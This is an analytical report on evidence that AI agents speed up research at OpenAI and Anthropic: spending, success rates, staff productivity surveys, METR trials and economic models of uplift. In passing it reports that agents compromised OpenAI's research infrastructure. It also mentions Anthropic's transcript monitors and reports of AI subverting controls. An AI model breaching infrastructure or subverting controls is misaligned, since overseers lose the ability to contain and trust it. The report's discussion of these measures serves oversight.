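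OpenAI published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. In October, daily spending had risen to $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Average running time had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Median spending had quadrupled since mid-August, while average running time had risen only about 1.8-fold. A median and an average aren't strictly comparable, but spending at the 90th percentile also more than tripled, so much of the increase in spending probably came from a higher cost per hour of agent time. The possible causes OpenAI lists include more expensive models and changes in how models and harnesses behave.

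Token output has grown even faster. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both Codex and ChatGPT. Part of this increase comes from switching from a chatbot to an agent. In a made-up example, a chatbot might answer a question in 500 tokens, while an agent might use 25,000 to write a test, run it and correct a mistake. That would be a 50-fold increase for one answer, though perhaps a better one. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens over the same period, but is very unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work.

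### What researchers delegate

OpenAI also sorted the tokens from its researchers' coding agents by phase of research, using Epoch AI's task list. In January, most went to code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training and test runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens.

This fits the evidence that agents are better at engineering than at choosing a direction. But token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Planning would make up a small share of tokens even if researchers followed an agent's advice on every major decision.

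Requests for help within OpenAI are a less technical record but may be more informative. Researchers now post fewer of them in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. If agents are answering those questions, they save time for both the stuck researcher and the expert who would have helped. More reliable infrastructure could also explain part of the decline.

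### Success rates

OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to agents, grouped by how long a person would probably need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so this figure doesn't measure how much time the agents saved.

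The success charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. The chart would show a 67% success rate (40 of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents.

In November, OpenAI used an updated method to estimate how often agents finish tasks without any intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are compatible with the claim that agents can work like an intern who handles work lasting several days, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

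OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. This could have a large effect because success rates vary widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 60% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the models. That is about as large as the increases OpenAI reported. Such a big shift in a few months seems unlikely, but monitoring was among the categories that had grown notably by August, so a change in the mix of tasks could explain part of the improvement.

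Anthropic has a similar record for Claude Code, in which it sorts tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Another Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can make the rate fluctuate in the short term.

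This measure is strict because a single correction makes a session a failure. Unclear outcomes apparently also count against Claude, whereas OpenAI's September charts exclude them. But engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice, so if they come to trust Claude and check its work less, the success rate will rise even if Claude makes as many mistakes as before.

Different meanings of "open-ended" probably explain why the 76% figure looks so much better than the result of the shadow evaluations, in which reviewers rejected both papers by AI agents. When training jobs keep crashing, nobody knows the cause in advance, but everyone can tell when the crashes stop. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Anthropic's record is good evidence that Claude can solve an unfamiliar engineering problem, but much weaker evidence that it can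 run a research project.

### More experiments per person

Of OpenAI's September figures, the number of experiments per active experimenter comes closest to measuring research itself. It rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use increased too, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments of the same size even without help from AI.

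On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. If demand is always that high, people can run more experiments only by getting more chips, making each experiment smaller, or wasting less chip time on crashes and slow code, which agents can help with. A small pilot can settle a question using little chip time, but it can also lead an agent to reject a good approach, as happened in the shadow evaluations.

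Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures. OpenAI had introduced the measures after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If those runs count as experiments, the August total includes some work on containing models rather than improving them.

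The average can also be misleading, because one of the benefits of agents, letting more people run experiments, can lower it. Suppose 100 people run 10 experiments each. Agents then help them run 12 each and allow 50 colleagues who had never run an experiment to run 2 each. The total rises by 30%, from 1,000 to 1,300, but the average falls from 10 to 8.7.

The number of experiments run also doesn't measure what anyone learned. Ten runs of one test with slightly different settings count ten times as much as a single careful experiment that answers the question. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, initiatives and tools than it can pursue, so choosing experiments well may matter more than running more of them.

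### Which measures would show progress

It is worth finding better records of daily work because they are available sooner than measurements of how fast a lab's models improve. METR notes that model improvement is a lagging measure, because nobody can observe a new ability until a model has it. Anyone using that measure would also have to work out how much of the improvement came from human research and from more computing power.

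In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some concern how much of AI R&D companies have automated, and others concern progress or oversight, meaning the ability to understand the work and catch errors in it. The researchers intended the measures to be used together. For example, they would worry more if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were also increasing. They suggested that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments. The table compares their main proposals with what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by November.

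| Proposed measure | What the two companies publish |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on R&D tasks | Results in system cards |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | Not among their listed measures |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Surveys from both |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Only indirect evidence, such as OpenAI's token share for planning |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's estimate of effort by research area |
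| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Anthropic's check of which past bugs Claude would have caught |
| Cases of AI subverting controls | Reports on individual incidents |
| Number of researchers | Not among their listed measures |
| How computing power is divided | Anthropic's figures for one week in July |
| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital | OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labor costs |
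| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Not among their listed measures |

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's own set of measures, which cover the share of AI R&D that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. To measure AI's share of R&D, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how staff did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model rated each category on Epoch AI's automation scale. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4 on the scale), weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work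 reached level 5.

If people no longer had to spend any time on the 26% of the work that Claude leads, and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), assuming the weights reflect the time people would need without AI. In practice, supervision takes time, but Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. The index doesn't measure how much time the supervision takes or how much the help saves.

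Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. These figures show the monitors' workload, but not how many harmful or mistaken actions they miss.

Three of the proposed measures would help most in distinguishing progress from activity. One is a randomized comparison of how long people take to complete tasks to the same standard with and without agents. Researchers now choose which tasks to delegate, so high success rates may partly reflect their choosing tasks that agents do well, a problem that random assignment removes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such trials take much more effort than surveys or tests, but a lab could start with a few common kinds of task.

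OpenAI's current estimate tracks people's contributions by research area and shows a 77% rise in safety and alignment contributions from January to September. A record of how researchers divide their days between coding, checking agents' work, planning and waiting for results would be more useful, because it would show whether delegation frees them for other work. If a researcher's coding falls from 50% to 10% of the week but checking agents takes up another 30%, the net saving is only 10% of the week, even if agents' running time rises enormously.

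The third is a regular breakdown of computing power, published with the number of experiments. If experiments per person and computing power for experiments per person both rise by half, the extra chips alone could explain the increase. But if the number of experiments of similar size rises by half on the same chips, people or agents must be using the chips better. Anthropic's snapshot covers only July 13 to 20, which is too short a period to show such a change. Quarterly figures could show it without disclosing what the experiments were about.

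## Staff surveys and the trials that test self-reported speed-ups

Company records show agents' hours and experiments, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI. Anthropic has asked its staff to estimate the difference. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the typical answer rose from about 1.5 times as much output with AI to about 4 times. Such answers call for caution because in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

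### Anthropic's surveys

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews. Anthropic wrote that staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and getting a 50% productivity boost. In the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offered bands such as 40–60% more done in the same time. The top band was anything over 100%, so someone 2.1 times as productive would have ticked the same box as someone ten times as productive, and the survey could hardly have produced a fourfold result.

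The later surveys let staff give any figure. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own AI R&D tasks, kept notes, and estimated their productivity gain. Anthropic reports these estimates as percentage increases, shown in the table as multiples (a 100% increase is 2×).

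| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in general | 132 | 1.5× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | Median about 4× |

To rule out a dangerous level of research ability in Opus 4.5, Anthropic required that the median boost be below 3× and that fewer than half of the participants believe the model could completely automate a junior researcher. The median was 2×, but the mean was 3.2×, which would have been over the limit. The median is the better choice for such a small group because one answer can shift the mean substantially. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and leaving out one person at 700% would lower the mean increase from 152% to about 115%.

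Most of the Opus 4.5 participants would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, which suggests that the harness contributed more to the gain than the latest improvement in the model.

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of Anthropic's research teams. Staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The model's system card, which seems to describe the same poll, reports a geometric mean of about 4× and wide variation in the answers.

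Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, so part of the rise from 2× to 4× is probably real. The Opus 4.5 survey sampled heavy users, who would tend to report larger gains than research staff in general, so the change in sample is unlikely to explain the rise since that survey. The wording may explain some of it, because the Mythos Preview poll specified a comparison with no AI at all. The Opus 4.5 card describes no such baseline, and some participants in its survey may have been comparing the new model with the one they already had.

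Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure at around the time of the Opus 4.6 survey. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that coding models provided a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%. Amodei seems to have meant the company's work as a whole, while the staff were estimating their own productivity.

### METR's review of the February 2026 survey

Anthropic also asked its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher (L4 at the company). This question had more influence on safety decisions because most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the models. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on the 16 survey responses to conclude that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating R&D. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided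 little evidence about the level of risk.

METR's most serious criticism of the questionnaire was that the answers were too coarse. Respondents had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought it practically impossible would have chosen the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45%, which is a wide range for a company trying to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

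The survey's framing could also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, which requires stricter safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought employees might therefore understate the model's abilities, and considered this a bigger problem than the small sample.

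Five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, so it could not correct answers that were mistakenly low.

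One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the point from its updated review.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. It also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Research could go much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, even though the model had not replaced a researcher. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the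 review but made no redactions.

Anthropic was more open about its next survey, which covered Mythos Preview. Of the 18 people who answered, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the harness. Anthropic published these answers without following up, and said it suspected the numbers would have gone down if it had. In a further survey about particular abilities, staff thought Mythos Preview would probably manage week-long tasks with a clear scope but were almost evenly divided about ambiguous ones, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post on a later system card.

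### What a fourfold gain would mean

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic probably has not achieved a fourfold gain in output. The post takes the claim of a fourfold gain to mean researcher uplift, a gain across all of a researcher's work rather than in coding alone.

Redwood Research's own estimate was about 1.55×, or about 1.75× for research engineering alone, both with low confidence. It thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5× than to 4×. If 4× were correct, Redwood Research would expect AI progress to be about 1.75 times as fast, and would shorten its median forecast for an AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3 years. A true fourfold gain should therefore be visible in how quickly models improve.

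Anthropic considers the poll result plausible but somewhat too high, and says limited computing power keeps individual productivity from translating directly into progress. It estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, whereas Redwood Research thought about fivefold uplift would be enough. That dispute depends on economic models, but both sides agree that the poll leaves a good deal of room for error.

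The two figures for uplift may conflict less than they seem to. If coding takes half the time a job requires, doing it four times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast, almost exactly Redwood Research's estimate. Respondents who answered "four times" with only their coding in mind could have been right about their coding. The poll asked about output on whole projects, but Anthropic says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. Kwa's higher estimate of more than 2×, which others at METR dispute, covers the effect of coding agents alone.

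In METR's survey of AI use at work, estimates of AI's benefit depended heavily on what METR asked. When it asked respondents how much faster AI had made them, the median answer was 3×. When it asked the same people how much more valuable the same tools had made their work, the median was between 1.4× and 2×, depending on the question.

### Work done only because AI made it cheap

Speed and value differ partly because people take on extra tasks. Suppose an analysis would take a researcher ten hours by hand but takes five with AI. The researcher then spends another hour having AI build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Doing both by hand would take 30 hours instead of six, an apparent speed-up of 5×. On the analysis, which the researcher would have done anyway, the speed-up is 2×.

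For this reason, a commenter on the Redwood Research post objected to measures that compare a company's current work with and without AI.

In 2025, Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including small fixes that people had long put off. Claude was involved in 60% of their work, so roughly 16% of everything they did was extra. If they were getting 50% more done in total, they were doing about 26% more of the work they would have done anyway (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26). This calculation is rough because it combines averages from separate questions.

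Anthropic's March 2026 poll avoids this problem in principle, because it covered projects that staff would have worked on regardless. But people may find that hard to imagine. A researcher who has used agents every day for a year has to remember which projects seemed worthwhile before, and estimate how long they would take without them, using skills that may have become rusty. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months.

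### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers can check self-reports by timing people on real tasks and deciding at random when they may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. A task that takes an hour without AI would have taken them about 71 minutes with it, while they would have thought it took about 48. Their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5.

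The trial did not establish why this happened. A plausible explanation is that waiting for a model and correcting its work can feel easier than writing code. People may also remember a function the model wrote in seconds better than the half hour they spent finding its bug.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers used early-2025 models, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, and many had little experience with the coding tool. The misjudgment may have outlasted the slowdown. In METR's later survey, respondents looking back at March 2025 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. They were different people doing different work, so they could have been right, but METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the gains they reported. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

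Dividing the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll by the trial's error of 1.5 gives about 2.7, but that error does not necessarily apply to the poll. The developers in the trial misjudged a small effect, and people may find a large one easier to recognize. Even a misjudgment of the same size would not be enough by itself to reduce a fourfold gain to Redwood Research's 1.55×. Most of the remaining gap would have to come from how respondents interpreted the question.

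### The second trial

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The results cover more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
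| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% reduction in task time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both new intervals include zero, so the results alone do not rule out that AI had no effect. METR still believes that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It also believes its estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the data.

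Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

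Holding back one such task can greatly lower the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 with AI, so AI makes the developer about 2.1 times faster. If the developer does not submit the long task, the other nine would take 18 hours by hand and 16.2 with AI, and the speed-up would appear to be only about 1.1 times.

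METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The time records became less reliable too, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. If an agent runs for an hour on one task while its user spends 50 minutes on another, it isn't clear whether the first task took an hour or ten minutes. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up had become.

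The second trial shows that a design that worked in early 2025 had stopped working within a year, partly because people had come to rely on the tools it was supposed to measure. Its results therefore do not show that reports of large gains are wrong.

### Why lab staff may differ

Lab staff have stronger models than the open-source developers METR studied had, and more of their code is for short-lived experiments, so AI probably speeds up their tasks more than METR found. The gain in their overall research productivity could still be modest, because coding is only part of the job.

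The size of the error in self-reports may also be different for Anthropic's staff. They have far more practice with agents than the developers of early 2025 had, which should help them judge the speed-up. But they work for the company that sells the model, and some of the surveys deliberately recruited the model's keenest users.

Even an accurate report of a large gain would not mean that a model could do a researcher's job. Months after the fourfold result, Anthropic still judged its newer Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated AI R&D.

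### Better surveys and trials inside a lab

METR and Redwood Research both want labs to improve their surveys, but they disagree about whom to ask. METR recommends surveying more people, using neutral wording and finer answer options, and reporting how long each participant had used the model. Redwood Research prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift to a representative sample, and prefers that an outside organization conduct the interviews. It also wants companies to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it.

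A lab could reconcile the two by asking different groups different questions. Most employees can say what they worked on last week, whether they would have done it without AI, and roughly how long it would have taken. Few have thought about whether the company would be better off with AI or with staff who worked twice as fast, so that question would suit a small, well-informed group better. Timing some of the tasks would show how far off the estimates were.

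A randomized trial would be more convincing, and a fairly small one could settle the main disagreement. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and measured the effect to within a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. A quarter as many tasks would double the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 1.4. If task times at a lab varied about as much, about 60 tasks would be enough to distinguish a 1.5× speed-up from a 4× one.

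A lab would also have some advantages over METR in running such a trial. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, with higher pay if necessary, to stop people from dropping out or withholding tasks. An employer can make the trial part of the job and have managers choose the tasks before anyone knows which will be done without AI. Some of METR's participants produced work of different quality with and without AI, so colleagues who don't know which work used AI could judge the results.

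Timing single tasks would still miss planning and would work poorly when people run agents in parallel. To measure researcher uplift, a lab could assign people whole weeks with or without AI and compare how much of an agreed list of work each person finished. If the staff's estimates of their own speed-up are right, this would sacrifice a lot of output. Someone who is four times as productive with AI loses three-quarters of a week's output for every week without it, so a group of 20 would lose 15 researcher-weeks of output in a single week. Randomizing access to the newest model, while everyone keeps the previous one, would sacrifice much less output and meet less resistance, but it would measure only the gain from one model to the next.

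## From more code to faster research: the economic models

No frontier lab has published a trial that times its researchers with and without AI. Economic models estimate researcher uplift indirectly, from something a lab can measure and assumptions about how research gets done. In July 2026, Kwa started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person and concluded that AI was probably making its researchers more than twice as productive. In November, Cotra started from the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving and estimated that AI was making them perhaps ten times as productive (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

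### Eight times the code

A bakery's production function would take in bakers and ovens and give loaves of bread. Doubling both would double the loaves, but doubling only the ovens would add less, because the same bakers have to tend them. Kwa applies the idea to a researcher, whose inputs are code and all other work, such as planning, analyzing results and writing. The most common form is called Cobb-Douglas:

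research output = code^*a* × (other work)^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* is the share of time that went to coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. Kwa also assumes, pessimistically, that AI helps only with coding, so the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code raises research output by about 41%.

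This differs from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up half of a job can never make the whole job more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, while in the Cobb-Douglas formula a researcher can replace some of one with more of the other. For example, when code is quick to write, testing twenty settings may be faster than reasoning out which is the most promising.

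### Why the degree of substitution hardly matters

How easily code can replace other work is an open question. Nuts and bolts are complements, since extra nuts are useless without bolts to put them on. Coal and gas are substitutes for a power plant that can burn either. A more general production function can represent both cases and everything between them. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

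research output = [*a* × code^*r* + (1 − *a*) × (other work)^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how much people shift toward an input when it becomes easier to produce. If an hour of coding starts to yield 1% more code, the best ratio of code to other work rises by σ percent. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily.

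Nobody knows σ for AI research, but the estimate of uplift barely depends on it. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers spend most of the time AI saves them on other work. They code for fewer hours, so their code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up produces the same eightfold rise.

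Two equations connect these quantities when researchers divide their time in the best way. With *g* as the speed-up per hour of coding,

researcher uplift = [*a* × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *a*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

rise in code output = *g*^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

For example, at σ = 2 and *a* = 0.5, the uplift is (*g* + 1)/2. If coding is 4.83 times faster, the uplift is 2.91, and code output rises by a factor of 4.83² / 2.91, or 8. Kwa's results for other values are in the table.

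| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The top row is hard to believe because it implies that researchers code for only about an hour and a half a week. Kwa therefore thinks σ is unlikely to be below 0.5.

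The estimate is stable partly by coincidence. A small change in σ has no effect on the uplift when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or 7.39, and Anthropic's figure was close to that. If output rose 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Measuring coding speed would not solve this. If a lab knew only that its staff coded eight times as fast, the uplift could be anything from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of σ. Kwa prefers code output because it also reflects how much time researchers thought coding was worth.

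The share of time spent on coding makes a larger difference. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 3.5 at *a* = 0.6 and 2 at *a* = 1/3.

### How much of the code counts

The calculation counts every merged line as equal to one from before 2025, but AI tends to use more lines for the same job. METR's 2025 trial gives a rough measure of this, because ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI. With AI they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is wordier by that factor, its eightfold rise shrinks to 8 / 1.83, or about 4.4, and the uplift to √4.4, or 2.1. Values of σ from 0.5 to 2 give uplifts between 2.2 and 2.0, so the choice of σ still matters little.

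The models of early 2025 may have been more or less wordy than later ones, and ten developers are a small sample. Kwa argues that wordiness cannot explain most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models do not seem much wordier. Even if all of that first increase was padding, the later rise from 2.5 to 8, a factor of 3.2, would still imply an uplift of about 1.8.

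AI also speeds up some kinds of code more than others. It may help a great deal with a plotting script but much less with a change to the main training system, where a mistake does more damage. In one version of Kwa's model, AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, which gives an uplift of about 2.5. Different mixes of the two kinds give 2.3 to 2.7. The correction for wordiness lowers that range to 1.8 to 2.1.

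Other code works but adds little to research. The formula accounts for some of this, because each extra line counts for less than the one before. But researchers may be producing more low-value code than it accounts for. If half of the merged lines were worth a tenth as much as the others, the eightfold rise would be equivalent to a 4.4-fold one (4 + 0.4), and the uplift would again be 2.1. If the code were also 1.83 times as wordy, the uplift would be 1.55.

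Such code can be only so low in value if people choose their tasks sensibly. Kwa estimates that AI makes most people less than 25 times faster at these side projects, so an hour spent on one produces less than 25 hours' worth of hand-written code. If that hour was better spent than an hour writing core code by hand, then side-project code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 4% as much as an hour's worth of hand-written core code.

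Researchers may not divide their time sensibly, though, because coding with agents can be more fun than coding used to be. Suppose they raise coding from half of their week to three-quarters, which halves the time for everything else. In the Cobb-Douglas version, eight times the code then gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.5), or 2, instead of 2.83. Someone sure that code cannot replace much other work could even take the eightfold rise as evidence that Anthropic's staff write more code than is useful.

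The average also depends on the number of contributors, which Anthropic's chart counts as everyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If 40 of 100 contributors had merged almost nothing and then stopped, the average would rise by two-thirds without anyone working faster. Correcting for this would lower an eightfold rise to 4.8-fold and the uplift to 2.2. Kwa thinks a large change of this kind is unlikely, and notes that if salespeople had started to merge a little code, they would have pulled the average down. Some of the code is also for products such as Cowork, so if AI has sped up product teams more than research teams, a company-wide average overstates the effect on research.

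Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to concluding so much from a single measure this early. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that roughly half of it could have very little value, so the real increase would be closer to 2.5-fold. That gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 from the spring. Rush also takes the question of who counts as a contributor more seriously.

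AI probably also speeds up work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. If it made that work just 1.3 times faster, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5. However, the uplift falls below 2 if padding and low-value code make up more than half of the merged lines, unless help with other work compensates. The measured wordiness alone comes close to that share, so the eightfold figure supports a range of roughly 1.6 to 3.2 better than a firm claim that the uplift exceeds 2.

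### From faster researchers to a faster lab

To get from researcher uplift to R&D acceleration, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines labor with experiment compute in another Cobb-Douglas formula:

pace of research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor means how many times faster researchers work. If labor and compute both double, so does the pace of R&D. If researchers become 2.83 times faster and compute stays the same, R&D acceleration is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the pace without more compute, researchers would have to work 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times faster.

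These figures cover only research on algorithms, meaning ways to get more from the same computing power. Models also improve because labs train them on more chips, and faster researchers do nothing for that part. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to growth in training compute, so

overall pace = 2/3 × labor^0.55 + 1/3

An uplift of 2.83 then makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed of overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3. Redwood Research's figure for doubling is about five, while Kwa's is only 3.5 because Kwa applied the exponents to progress as a whole.

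Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. They change the answer a lot.

| Exponent on labor | Algorithm research with 2.83× uplift | Uplift that doubles algorithm research | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 10× | 21× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 4× | 6.3× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 2.7× | 3.7× |

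Redwood Research says that in a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubling overall progress requires an uplift of about 8. Anthropic's April estimate of ten times the observed uplift, taken literally and applied to its staff's fourfold figure, would mean an uplift of 40 and an exponent on labor of only about 0.25.

### How experiment compute limits the gain

The low exponents represent a lab that has more ideas than it has chips to test them. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time it takes to run experiments was the main limit on how much abundant AI labor could speed up progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

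Agents also use chips. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a lab takes those chips from its experiments, it gains labor but loses some of the other input, experimental compute. Agents can offset part of this loss by making experiments run faster or catching a bug before a long run starts.

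Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, so fast enough researchers could produce any pace of progress on a fixed set of chips. A CES formula with σ below 1 does have a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that limit with equal weights on labor and compute. If σ is about 0.7, progress in algorithms can never exceed about 6 times today's pace without more compute. At 0.83 the limit is 32 times, and at 1 there is none. The economic estimates that the post cites imply limits from about 2 to about 100 times.

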